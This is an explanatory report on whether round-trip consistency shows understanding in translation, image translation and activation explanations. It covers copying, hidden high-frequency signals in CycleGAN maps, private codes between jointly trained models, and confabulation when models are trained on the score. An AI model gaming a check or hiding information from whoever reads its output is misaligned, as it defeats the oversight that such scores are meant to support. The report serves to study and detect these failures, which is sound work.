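# Cycle consistency as evidence of understanding in translation, captioning and code generation

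## What a round trip tests and what it leaves open

A round trip turns an input into another form and then back, so that someone can compare the result with the input. For example, a tenant in Lisbon who reads no Portuguese wants to tell her landlord that the kitchen tap is leaking. She has a program translate her sentence into Portuguese and then translate the Portuguese back into English, which gives "The faucet in the kitchen is dripping." She still cannot read the Portuguese, but she now has some reason to think it is adequate.

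Researchers run the same check on AI systems that caption pictures, describe programs or put a language model's internal states into words. If the round trip returns something equivalent to the input, the two steps are cycle consistent. Researchers usually hope to draw the stronger conclusion that the system understood the input well enough to express it correctly in the intermediate text, but a successful round trip alone is not enough to show this.

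### The score and its appeal

Call the input x. A forward step F produces the intermediate form, or message, which for the tenant is the Portuguese sentence. A backward step B rebuilds the input from the message. A similarity measure, sim, scores how close the rebuilt input is to the original. It may count shared words, run a program's unit tests (small automatic checks of its behaviour) or demand exact equality. The round-trip score is the expected value of that similarity:

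score = E[ sim(x, B(F(x))) ]

The round-trip score is an expected value because language models' outputs are partly random, so the same sentence may produce a different result on each run. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) estimate it by sampling several messages for each input, rebuilding the input one or more times from each message, and averaging the similarities. They borrowed the round-trip idea from software testing, where a programmer may check that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, without having to specify the correct compressed version.

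Much of the check's appeal is that it needs no reference answers. Human translations and hand-written descriptions of code take skilled labour to produce, and they cover a narrow range of material. The check also lets the judge compare things in a form they can read, as when the tenant compares English with English. A supervisor who cannot assess an AI system's output directly might do the same, and treat the score as an oversight signal, a measurement that helps people decide whether to trust the system. However, the landlord receives the Portuguese, which the tenant's comparison does not check directly.

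### Relabelling the message

A system that captions pictures and draws pictures from captions could swap the words "red" and "blue" and still reproduce every picture perfectly. It would caption a red circle "a blue circle", then draw a red circle from that caption. But every caption of a red or blue thing would be false, and someone who had only the captions would imagine the wrong colour.

The trick works for any reversible relabelling. Let π be a rule that exchanges messages for one another without ever merging two of them, and let π⁻¹ undo it. Put π after the forward step, so that F′(x) = π(F(x)), and π⁻¹ before the backward step, so that B′(m) = B(π⁻¹(m)). Then, for every input,

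B′(F′(x)) = B(π⁻¹(π(F(x)))) = B(F(x))

A round-trip score tests the two steps together and can't test the intermediate message on its own. If the first step produces a different message but the second step still rebuilds the same input, the score doesn't change. A stricter similarity measure or a larger set of inputs won't detect the difference as long as the rebuilt inputs stay the same.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) connects this to the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, a receiver acts on the signal, and both win if the act fits the state. With two states and two signals, there are two conventions that always succeed, and they have equal payoffs, so what a signal means depends on which convention the pair has settled on.

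Odd conventions can survive a round trip even when messages must also look normal. CycleGAN, a method for translating images of one kind into another without matched examples, requires both that its outputs resemble typical images of the target kind and that the round trip succeed. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, added the round trip because resemblance alone would let a large network match inputs to target images in any random order. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that the two requirements together still allow different solutions. Suppose a pair of steps meets both requirements perfectly, and some reversible reshuffling of the inputs preserves their overall distribution. Applying the reshuffling before the forward step and undoing it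 after the backward step gives a different pair that is also perfect. They also proved the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one such reshuffling.

They then trained a CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits and used a separate classifier to identify the outputs. The natural solution is to leave each digit unchanged, but the network tended to permute the digits, for example turning 2s into 6s and 6s into 2s. Only one of the 3,628,800 permutations of ten digits leaves them all unchanged.

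This shows that the score permits unintended solutions, but not how often real systems arrive at them. Moriakov and colleagues suspect that the design of the networks does much to keep them near the intended solution. A language model that learned English from people also starts with "red" meaning red. But in both cases the constraint comes from something other than the score.

### What "understanding" will mean

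In this report, a system understands an input if its message is true of the input, can be used by a reader that never trained with the system, and changes correctly when one detail of the input changes. The system with crossed colour names fails because a reader that never trained with it would draw the wrong colours from its captions.

A message can be good enough to rebuild the input and still be false, so truth needs its own condition. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this argument about systems that describe a language model's internal states, but it holds generally. A caption that reads "the Eiffel Tower, finished in 1920 by a shipbuilder from Lyon" would let most people redraw the tower, because the name is enough to identify it and the false details don't affect the drawing. Šekrst and Geld compare the case with Saul Kripke's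 observation that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving its meaning.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) distinguishes whether the rebuilt input depends on a claim in the message from whether that claim is true. It tests dependence by flipping one claim at a time and rebuilding the input. A reader trained with the writer can rely heavily on a false claim. Replacing that reader with an independent one shows whether the wording works for other readers or depends on conventions between the two steps.

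A message may distinguish an input from unrelated ones and still leave many of its details unsettled. Denamganaï tested a released system that explains a model's internal states, using the system's own backward step as judge. The explanations fitted their states better than explanations from other conversations did in all 320 comparisons. But they fitted better than fluent alternatives with one false claim, such as "copyright" where the conversation had concerned trademarks, only 60.2% of the time, with 50% being chance. That figure comes from 35 conversations and one system, and its margin of error includes chance.

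These three conditions are a working test of functional understanding only, not a theory of mind. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes functional understanding as, roughly, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and distinguishes it from the embodied and experiential understanding of humans. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) offers a much fuller theory, with three levels of understanding: forming concepts, tracking facts about the world, and finding compact principles that replace memorised facts. It ties each level to structures inside the network, which cannot be examined by comparing inputs and outputs.

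### How much a pass is worth

A pass is evidence of understanding to the extent that a system without understanding would have failed. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose a system is equally likely, before the test, to understand its inputs or to rely on a shortcut, meaning any way of passing without doing the intended task in the middle. A system that understands passes 95% of the time. If the shortcut passes 90% of the time, then after a pass

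P(understands | pass) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The tester has learned almost nothing. The answer depends much more on how often the shortcut passes than on how often the system that understands does. If the shortcut passes only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. In the first case, raising the pass rate of the system that understands from 95% to 100% raises the answer only to 53%.

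Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, apply similar reasoning to exams. A short exam works on people because they misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions so that each misunderstanding leads to a wrong answer. Language models may misunderstand in other ways, in which case a good mark is weaker evidence of understanding. Seven models, including GPT-4o, correctly defined concepts such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed about 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example of the concept. Those models and their failure rates are now out of date, but a test still needs questions that catch the ways a model might misunderstand.

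A round trip therefore has to be judged by the shortcuts it lets through. There are five main ones:

- Copying: the message carries the input over unchanged, as when an old translation program left a word untranslated and the word came back intact.
- A hidden signal: the message looks right, but a pattern too faint for people to notice carries the input, as has happened in image translation.
- Guessing: the backward step works out the input from its context or from prior knowledge, and hardly needs the message.
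- A private code: the two steps share a convention in which the words do not have their ordinary meaning, a problem that recurs in audits of activation explanations.
- Shared errors: both steps make the same mistake, so that "library" becomes the French *librairie*, which is a bookshop, and returns as "library".

Guessing is the easiest to measure. Allamanis and colleagues replace the message with an uninformative one and run the backward step again. The resulting score is the no-message baseline, and only the part of the original score above it can be credited to the message. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), for example, has models turn a number from 0 to 100 into a probability word and then turn the word back into a number. Answering 50 every time, without reading the word, gives an average error of 25 points, and four of the 19 models tested did not beat that. A model that returns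 only five different numbers will be off by at least 5 points on average, however consistently it uses its words, so zero is not the right target either.

Subtracting the baseline does not correct for a private code, because in that case the backward step does depend on the message, and the score falls sharply when the message is missing.

### What a failure leaves open

A single low score from one round trip doesn't show what went wrong. If the tenant's sentence comes back as "The kitchen is crying", the Portuguese may be nonsense, or it may be good Portuguese that the program garbled on the way back. The similarity measure can also be at fault, since a count of shared words penalises "faucet" for "tap".

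Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, got further by using many readers. They had 16 models turn arithmetic expressions into word problems, then had each model try to recover the expressions from every model's problems. They filtered out word problems that contained mathematical notation, to block the most obvious form of copying. Gemini-3.1-Pro recovered 4.4% of the expressions from Gemma-3-27B's word problems, while Gemma recovered 64.8% from Gemini's.

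They attributed a failure to the writer if none of the 16 readers recovered the expression. If at least one did, they counted the word problem as adequate and attributed the failure to the readers that got it wrong. By this rule, 73.6% of failures came from the writer. Smaller panels gave rates as high as 91.1%, because adding a reader can only shift failures away from the writer, and a panel of more than 16 might lower the rate again. When every reader failed, agreement on one wrong expression suggested that the word problem clearly described the wrong thing, while varied answers suggested that it was garbled or ambiguous.

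### Testing with the score and training on it

Measuring the round-trip score leaves both steps of the round trip unchanged, but training on it pushes them toward whatever raises the score, including shortcuts. Allamanis and colleagues consider it unlikely that an ordinarily trained model would ignore its instructions and recite the input as its "description", but they add that this can arise naturally if developers train on the score itself.

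Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, showed that an intermediate message can get much worse when training rewards only the final output. Their chain ran from French through English to German rather than back to French, but the English had the same position as the message in a round trip. They measured quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. Before joint training, the German scored 16.30 and the English 27.18. Training only the second translator raised the German to 22.37 and left the English unchanged. Training both raised the German about two points further, to 24.51, but lowered the English by nearly fifteen points, to 12.38.

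An added reward for fluent English recovered much of the loss, but a fluent sentence doesn't necessarily carry the right meaning. Lee and colleagues give the example of two models that might use the sentence "democracy is a political system" to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, found a subtler form of this problem in a picture-guessing game. A speaker and a listener that train together can form conventions unlike human ones even when the sentences are fluent and fit the picture.

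The problem persists in models built since those small ones. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a translation model trained only on an automatic score for meaning, without translating back. It began to produce vague paraphrases and copy words from the source, and its word-level accuracy fell while the score stayed high. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports a case closer to a round trip, from training three open models to explain internal states. As the rebuilt states became more accurate, confabulation (fluent but false claims about the thing described) became more common.

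Training a model on its round-trip score can improve the forward translation. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) took a translation model that already covered some 200 languages and rewarded it for preserving English sentences when it translated them into another language and back, with a penalty for straying far from its original behaviour. The forward translations improved in all six languages tested. On a 100-point measure of character overlap, the smaller of their two models gained between 0.9 points, for Bhojpuri, and 4.5, for Dyula. Because a model might earn the reward even if the intermediate translation was nonsense, they also had separate language models rate the translations' fluency, which rose in five of the six languages and fell very slightly in Bhojpuri. They could establish the gains in accuracy only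 because they had human translations of the test sentences, which a round trip is supposed to make unnecessary.

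## Translating a text out and back

Psychologists were using round trips to check human translators' work decades before free translation programs existed. Questions in a multilingual questionnaire must mean the same thing in every language, but the researcher who wrote them can rarely read every version. So one bilingual person translates the questionnaire, a second translates it back, and the researcher compares the result with the original. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, did much to make this procedure standard. He had 94 bilinguals from the University of Guam, who together covered ten languages, translate or back-translate six essays on three kinds of subject at two levels of difficulty.

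Brislin used five criteria to decide whether two versions were equivalent. Some involved comparing their meanings, and others involved checking whether people responded to the translation as they did to the original. Because people read the translation itself in a test of responses, it can catch faults that comparing the original English with the back-translated English would miss.

In *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, Coulthard (2013) doubts that back-translation adds much when the translators are good. Two expert translators worked on a health questionnaire and discussed the problems they met. A back-translation of a preliminary draft revealed no problems that they had not discussed, and it missed many that they had. This was only one draft, and Coulthard set out in the thesis to show that experts can do without back-translation.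 Still, Coulthard's explanation is plausible that back-translation exposes a translator's poor command of a language rather than the quality of the translation.

### Copying and the early failures

Free translation websites let people who knew no second language check a translation by translating it back. By 2005 most specialists in machine translation distrusted this check, but hardly anyone had measured how unreliable it was. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, translated four texts of about 100 sentences each out and back with five free online systems. He scored the forward translations against human translations and the round trips against the original texts, using two measures of word overlap, BLEU and the F-score.

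Round trips are a good guide only if the systems with the best round-trip scores also have the best forward scores. The correlation between the two scores, where 1 means they rise together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, was −0.04 for BLEU and 0.61 for the F-score. Somers considered even 0.61 nowhere near useful for choosing a system. On two of the four texts, the system with the best forward score came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

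He then tested whether users could at least tell from a round trip that a text was hard to translate. A children's story, some weather forecasts and a set of phrase-book entries got better forward translations than three harder texts. But the round-trip BLEU scores were about the same for all six, and their correlation with the forward scores was −0.31.

One of Somers's examples shows how a bad translation can get a good score. Babelfish, a popular system of the time, translated "tit for tat" into *melharuco para o tat*, which is meaningless in Portuguese, and then translated that back into "tit for tat". It had translated "tit" as the name of a bird, which translated back to "tit", and left "tat" unchanged.

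Leaving a word untranslated raises the score especially when the similarity measure counts matching words. Suppose two systems translate "The ministry reclassified the biotech firm" into German. The first has no translation for two of the words and copies them, giving *Das Ministerium reclassified die biotech Firma*. When it translates back, it leaves those two words unchanged, so it reproduces the original exactly and gets a perfect score. The second system translates everything, giving *Das Ministerium stufte das Biotechnologieunternehmen neu ein*. This comes back as "The ministry reclassified the biotechnology company", which matches only four of the six original words. The first system therefore scores higher, although a German reader would much prefer the second translation.

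Copying is an extreme case of word-by-word translation, which those systems often fell back on when they could not analyse a sentence, and which tends to reverse cleanly. BLEU also gives credit for the right words in the wrong order. One sentence about a Russian court case came back as gibberish, but it kept about two thirds of the original words and would have scored 0.59 out of 1. Somers therefore acknowledged that the automatic scores might be partly to blame, and wanted to repeat the experiments with human ratings. A year later, in *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, van Zaanen and Zwarts combined several systems to reduce the effect of any one system's errors, and still concluded that the method did not work.

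Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested the copying explanation by comparing results with and without copying. They trained five statistical (pre-neural) translation systems for each of six language directions. Each system could either copy unknown words into its output or drop them. With copying, the correlation between round-trip and forward BLEU lay between −0.90 and −1.00, so systems that translated worse in the forward direction tended to score higher on the round trip. Without copying, the correlation lay between 0.99 and 1.00.

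The figures are so extreme partly because of the experiment's design. The five systems differed only in how many phrase pairs they kept in their dictionaries, and five points that vary with a single setting can easily fall close to a line. When only the systems' ranking was considered, the correlations without copying ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. They were still higher than with copying in all six directions, which is good evidence that copying did much to lower them.

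Neural systems copy fewer words than statistical ones. In the two translation directions that Zhuo and colleagues checked, a neural system copied about 9% of words, mostly names that are the same in both languages, while a statistical system copied 17% to 21%.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

The similarity measure may also have been at fault. In *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, Moon, Cho and Park (2020) replaced word overlap with measures that use a language model to represent the meanings of words or sentences as lists of numbers, and then compare those lists. Such measures rate "faucet" and "tap" as similar. They had some reason for optimism, because Aiken and Park (2010) had found that human ratings of round trips and of forward translations were correlated.

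Moon and colleagues took translations by the systems that entered WMT19, a 2019 translation competition in which people had rated the output, and used Google Translate to translate them back. They then correlated the round-trip scores with the human ratings, for both whole systems and single sentences. The table gives averages over seven translation directions into English and eight out of it. BERTScore is one of the two meaning-based measures.

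| Score | Systems, into English | Systems, out of English | Sentences, into English | Sentences, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward BLEU, with a human reference | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Round-trip BLEU | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Round-trip BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Comparing meanings helped a lot and beat the best earlier method that needed no reference translation, but it did much worse than simply counting word matches with a human reference. The averages also combine very different results. For whole systems, the correlation was 0.95 from English to German and 0.07 from English to Chinese.

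All the WMT19 systems were neural, yet from English to Czech the round-trip BLEU score had a correlation of −0.63 with human ratings. Comparing meaning instead of wording raised the correlation to 0.47. Copying is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation for the old failures, and a measure that penalizes good paraphrases can mislead even without copying.

When Moon and colleagues kept only the best few systems, the correlations generally fell towards zero or below it. A round trip was better at telling good systems from bad ones than at ranking the good ones, which is harder and is what matters for strong models. They also tried eight German-to-English systems for the return trip, and the one that produced the best English did not give the best correlation. They suggest that some return systems repair too many of the forward translation's errors. If a forward translation shortens "Kim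 Jong Un" to "Kim", a return system trained on a lot of news may restore the full name, so the loss doesn't show up when the result is compared with the original.

Crone, Power and Weldon tried a similar method on single sentences in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2020) and got much worse results. They took 7,000 English sentences with German translations that professional translators had rated, and used Google Translate to translate the German back into English. Word-based measures had correlations of 0.05 to 0.08 with the ratings, and meaning-based measures had correlations of 0.07 to 0.11. A quick test on English to Chinese gave a higher correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the competition organisers' baseline.

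The ratings may be partly at fault. In one case, raters gave 87 out of 100 to a German translation that merely repeated the name "Wakan Tanka", though the original sentence was about traditional religious beliefs. Copying also remained a problem, because the round trip still got full marks when the forward system left a whole sentence in English. This happened mostly with titles and names, some of which a good translator would also have left unchanged.

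Moon and colleagues' 0.95 and Crone and colleagues' 0.11, both from English to German, differ largely because the first comes from judging systems and the second from judging sentences. A system's score is an average over a whole test set, which cancels out many of the chance variations in single sentences. Moon and colleagues' own figure for single sentences from English to German was only 0.19. The tenant in Lisbon has one sentence to check, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for her.

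### Starting from the other language

Zhuo and colleagues got their best results with neural systems by putting the translation step under test last. To test translation from English into Portuguese, for example, one can start with a Portuguese text, translate it into English, and translate that back into Portuguese. The similarity measure then compares the final output directly with text that a person wrote.

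They tried both orders with two neural models, on 380 translation directions among 20 languages. When the tested step came first, as in the tenant's check, the correlation between round-trip and forward BLEU was 0.78 for one model and 0.83 for the other. When it came last, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.95. With BERTScore the increase was larger, from 0.53 for both models to 0.88 and 0.90. The reversed trip needs text in the target language but not matching translations.

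These correlations are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, each point is a pair of languages, so part of the agreement arises because some languages are harder for a model to translate in either direction. Second, the round-trip scores were predicting another automatic score, not human ratings. When compared with human ratings of single sentences, a combination of round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.22 from Chinese to English and 0.44 from English to German. COMET-QE, a model trained to predict such ratings, reached 0.47 and 0.64 without any round trip, and adding the round-trip scores raised those figures only to 0.48 and 0.67.

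Their defence against copying may be more useful. They paired every forward system with every backward system and averaged the results, instead of having each system translate its own output back. This is a version of the independent reader, applied to translation. They tested it on a group of two systems that copied and three that didn't. When each system translated its own output back, the correlation between estimated and actual quality was −0.30. With the mixed pairs it was 0.98, and the copying systems were easy to spot.

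### Learning to translate from round trips

Researchers have also used round trips to train translation systems when matched texts were scarce or missing. In dual learning, which He and colleagues introduced in 2016, two models that translate in opposite directions start from a modest amount of matched text. One then translates an English sentence into French, the other tries to recover the English, and both learn from how well the recovery goes. Copying the English would make recovery easy, so the reward also includes a score from a separate model of French, which is low when the intermediate sentence isn't plausible French. Unsupervised translation, which groups around Lample and Artetxe developed soon afterwards, uses no matched text. Such a system usually starts from a rough alignment of the two vocabularies. It also learns to restore sentences after words have been randomly deleted and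 swapped, which plain copying cannot do, and which trains its French output stage to write French. It then translates French sentences into rough English, learns to recover the French originals, and does the same in the other direction. In the common version, the step that writes the rough translation isn't rewarded when the recovery succeeds, so training does not directly encourage it to hide information about the original in the translation. Moon and colleagues mention that Lample's group also used round-trip BLEU to choose among trained models.

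### Lost in Translation

Large language models now translate well between major languages, so it is hard to find a judge that knows the languages better than the model being tested. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) therefore return to the round trip in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, where the judge only has to compare two English texts.

They also argue that the usual multilingual tests measure something else. One such test consists of competition mathematics problems in many languages. Across six model variants, scores on it correlated at 0.94 with scores on a similar test in English, and at −0.09 with users' ratings of the models on LMArena, a website where people vote between chatbot answers. The researchers also examined one model's mistakes and found that most were errors of logic or arithmetic in problems it had understood.

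Their own benchmark, Lost in Translation, has 1,600 samples, made by translating 200 English texts along eight routes each. Every route passes through four languages before returning to English. The African route, for example, uses Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic. A fifth of the texts are academic abstracts and another fifth are informal writing full of slang and idiom. The rest test features beyond literal content, such as politeness, implication and the links between sentences.

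An AI judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the back-translated English with the original and lists the errors. It follows a scheme from professional translation that deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as invented content or a complete loss of meaning. A text passes if it keeps at least 80 of its 100 points, so a single critical error fails it. The main score is the percentage of texts that pass.

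The strongest of the 22 model configurations, Gemini-3-Flash, passed 97.0% of texts on the three routes through well-resourced languages and 59.2% on the African and South American routes. The next best model on those two routes passed 32.0%, and several passed almost none. The texts and the judge were the same on every route, so the difference between routes must come from the languages. Most of the 22 models have openly available weights, and stronger models have appeared since, so the absolute scores are already dated.

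A chain of translations makes the test harder, but it also makes the score harder to interpret. English to English through four languages takes five steps. If each step independently kept a text acceptable 90% of the time, then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, would survive the whole trip, which is close to what Gemini-3-Flash managed on the poorly resourced routes. In reality the steps differ. The South American route alternates Portuguese and Spanish with Quechua and Guarani, and the final score does not reveal where the meaning went missing. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend separate tests for each language. (Chains also appear in tests of document editing, where the model undoes its own changes.)

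### What the 0.94 correlation rests on

The strongest claim for the method is that round-trip scores have a rank correlation of 0.94 with LMArena ratings. This figure comes from simpler trips, from English into one language and back, rather than from the 1,600 samples. The languages were Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. All seven are well resourced, so the correlation doesn't show that the scores are reliable in Hausa or Guarani, where the benchmark's results are most striking.

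It also rests on six points. Skorobogat and colleagues used Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Qwen3-235B, each in a version that reasons at length before answering and a version that does not. A rank correlation compares two orderings. If d is the difference between a model's places in the two lists and n is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For six models, the denominator in Spearman's formula is 210. A correlation of 0.94 means that the squared rank differences (Σd²) sum to 2, since 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94. The two rankings must therefore be identical except that one pair of neighbours has swapped places. If one model had instead finished two places from its position on LMArena, and the two it passed had each moved by one, the correlation would have been 0.83.

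Agreement this close would be unlikely by chance. Only six of the 720 possible orders of six models agree this well or better, which gives the p-value of 0.008 that Skorobogat and colleagues report. But that calculation treats the six models as independent, and they are three pairs of closely related models. The researchers had a good reason for choosing them, because mixing strong and weak models would produce a high correlation on almost any test. They also say that they offer the correlations as a contrast between benchmarks and not as standalone tests, but the phrase "almost perfectly" in their abstract does not convey that caution.

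LMArena users vote on whole answers, and most of them are not asking for a translation. They may prefer a model for its knowledge, tone or layout. The correlation is some evidence that models that do well on round trips also write answers people like in those seven languages, but much weaker evidence that the intermediate translations are accurate.

### Whether silent repairs would show

Skorobogat and colleagues built a second test around the old objections. It uses 60 sentences on the same eight routes, which gives 480 samples. There are 12 sentences for each of five difficulties: idioms, words with several meanings, shifts between formal and casual language, misleading sentence structures, and physical words for abstract things, as in "a heavy decision". Idioms were hardest, with an average pass rate of 35.3%, and the abstract uses of physical words were easiest, at 54.8%. Models ranked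 in nearly the same order as on the main benchmark, with a correlation of 0.95.

They conclude that the classical criticisms of round trips largely don't apply to current models. The matching ranks cannot establish this. Both tests use the same models, the same routes and the same kind of final comparison, so if the comparison misses a fault in one test, it will miss it in the other. The models' scores on the second test also ranged from about 5% to 71%, and almost any two tests of general ability would rank such widely spread models similarly.

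Their more direct evidence comes from reading some of the intermediate translations. When one was awkward or too literal, stronger models often carried the awkwardness forward, apparently because they were following the instruction to translate faithfully. If models generally behave this way, an early error should remain visible in the final text. However, Skorobogat and colleagues do not report how often models did this and how often they repaired the text. They also instructed the models at every step to use "natural, idiomatic" language and not to translate word for word, which could encourage a model to remove the oddities that would reveal a mistake.

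Faithful translation can also hide an error. Suppose a model translates "kick the bucket" literally into Swahili, so that a reader would think of someone kicking an actual bucket. If every later step is equally literal, the phrase returns to English as "kick the bucket", and the judge finds nothing wrong. The "tit for tat" example has the same problem, though the translator here is much better. The low pass rate for idioms suggests that they often don't survive translation through four languages, but it doesn't show how many of those that returned intact were translated correctly along the way.

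The judge sees only the English at each end, so it would also miss a silent repair. How often repairs happen probably depends on how easily the model can guess the original. It might restore a famous name or a stock phrase, but it could not restore a telephone number that an earlier step had dropped.

Using a different model for the return trip, as in Zhuo and colleagues' mixed pairs, would expose habits that stay hidden when one model translates both ways, but the return model could still guess what the original said. Moon and colleagues suspected return systems of restoring "Kim Jong Un" even though those systems were independent of the forward ones, and any model trained on enough text could do the same. Texts full of details that nobody could guess would make such repairs harder. Someone who knows the languages could also read the intermediate translations for a sample of the trips.

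## Image translation that hides the answer in the picture

Anyone reading the intermediate text could see when an old translation program had copied a word, but an image can carry a copy in detail too faint to see. The best-known example occurs when CycleGAN, the image translation method described earlier, turns aerial photographs into street maps.

### How CycleGAN learns

CycleGAN learns this task from a collection of photographs and a collection of maps, with no record of which photograph matches which map. One generator network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Each kind of image also has a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real examples from generated ones. As the map discriminator improves, training adjusts F to make its maps look more real.

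Since the discriminators alone would accept a flawless map of the wrong place, training also reduces a cycle loss, which measures how far the images are from the originals after a round trip in each direction:

cycle loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

The bars stand for the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images. The reasoning was that if F's output must look like a map, and G must rebuild the photograph from it, F will have to put the roads, buildings and water in the right places.

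In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Jun-Yan Zhu and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn street photographs into label maps, which colour each pixel according to the object it shows. With only the discriminators, the system produced the same label map for every photograph. With only the cycle loss, it labelled 10% of pixels correctly, so it learned almost nothing about the intermediate image from the round trip alone. With both, it labelled 58% correctly.

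Aerial photographs rebuilt from street maps were often very close to the originals. This is odd, because a street map doesn't show the colour of a roof.

### The dots on the roof

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found out how the photographs came back so exactly. (Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it a new photograph of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey on the generated map, but the dots were back in place in the rebuilt photograph. They saw the same thing with nearly every aerial photograph, and with other kinds of images.

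Increasing the local contrast of the generated map showed that areas that had looked blank were full of fine texture. A real map treated the same way had no such texture.

To test whether the texture carried the missing details, they then added random noise to the map before G received it. Noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which people can't see, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in a faint, high-frequency pattern, which varies sharply from pixel to pixel, rather than in the broad areas of colour that a person reads as a map.

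To learn more about how the pattern worked, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree at two different places in the photograph's grass field and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. But G didn't reliably draw a tree when they added the change for one tree to a map of a different place, so the pattern's effect depended on the rest of the image.

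They connected this to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network produce a wrong output. They chose a target photograph x and an unrelated map y, then adjusted y's pixels little by little until G turned it into x. This worked from almost any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as before. The search minimises ‖G(y) − x‖. The cycle loss trains F to minimise ‖G(F(x)) − x‖, which is nearly the same goal, so it trains F to produce adversarial examples for G.

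An ordinary attack targets a fixed network, but here G was training too. As training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to produce the target photograph, so G was becoming more sensitive to faint patterns. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) class the case as collusion in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems. The word need not imply intention, because developing the code together lowers the loss that both generators share. A separately trained map-to-photograph model would not be rewarded for turning that texture into dots.

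### Why the photograph doesn't fit in the map

Counting bits shows why the cycle loss favours this. A patch of roof 4 pixels by 4, where each pixel is light or dark with equal probability, has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible patterns, so recording one takes 16 bits. If a real map fills the patch with one of four flat colours, for building, road, grass or water, recording the colour takes only 2 bits. Given only four different map patches, G can produce at most four different roof patches, so at least 65,532 of the patterns cannot be recovered exactly. If the colour shows only that the patch is a building, G will get 8 of the 16 pixels wrong on average, whatever it draws.

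But an image file can hold far more than 2 bits. It stores each pixel's brightness as a number from 0 to 255. If F writes 200 where the roof is light and 201 where it is dark, the patch still looks solid grey, but it now carries all 16 bits. G can rebuild every pattern, and the average error falls from 8 pixels to none. This lowers the cycle loss, just as a better map would.

A perfect discriminator would reject the patch, because real maps have a single flat grey there, and no pair of generators could then reduce the cycle loss to zero. Actual discriminators miss the pattern. *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) suggests this may be because they are never given a real and a generated image of the same scene to compare.

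Bashkirova and colleagues also trained CycleGAN to turn video game frames into label maps. It labelled one car as part building and part tree but still rebuilt the car perfectly, so the round-trip score did not reflect the mistake.

The bit count explains why an exact return requires hiding when one kind of image holds more information than the other, but hiding may also occur when the two hold the same amount. Bashkirova and colleagues also translated images of one computer-generated actor into another, with the same actions and background, so that each image had a single correct counterpart, and they found signs of a hidden signal. Training with added noise, which makes such a signal useless, cut the translation error by about a third.

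### Removing the hidden signal

Adding noise during training is one of several ways to destroy the pattern before the backward step can use it. *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (Porav, Musat and Newman, 2019) puts a denoising network between the two generators. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler filter and compares all three methods on microscope images of cell nuclei.

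They wanted to train StarDist, a program that finds nuclei, without having experts mark thousands of them by hand. They drew random ellipses as outlines of nuclei, used CycleGAN to turn these into realistic microscope images, and used the results as training data. Hidden signals can spoil such data. In one severe case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but the backward step recovered almost the whole original drawing, including nuclei that weren't visible in the image.

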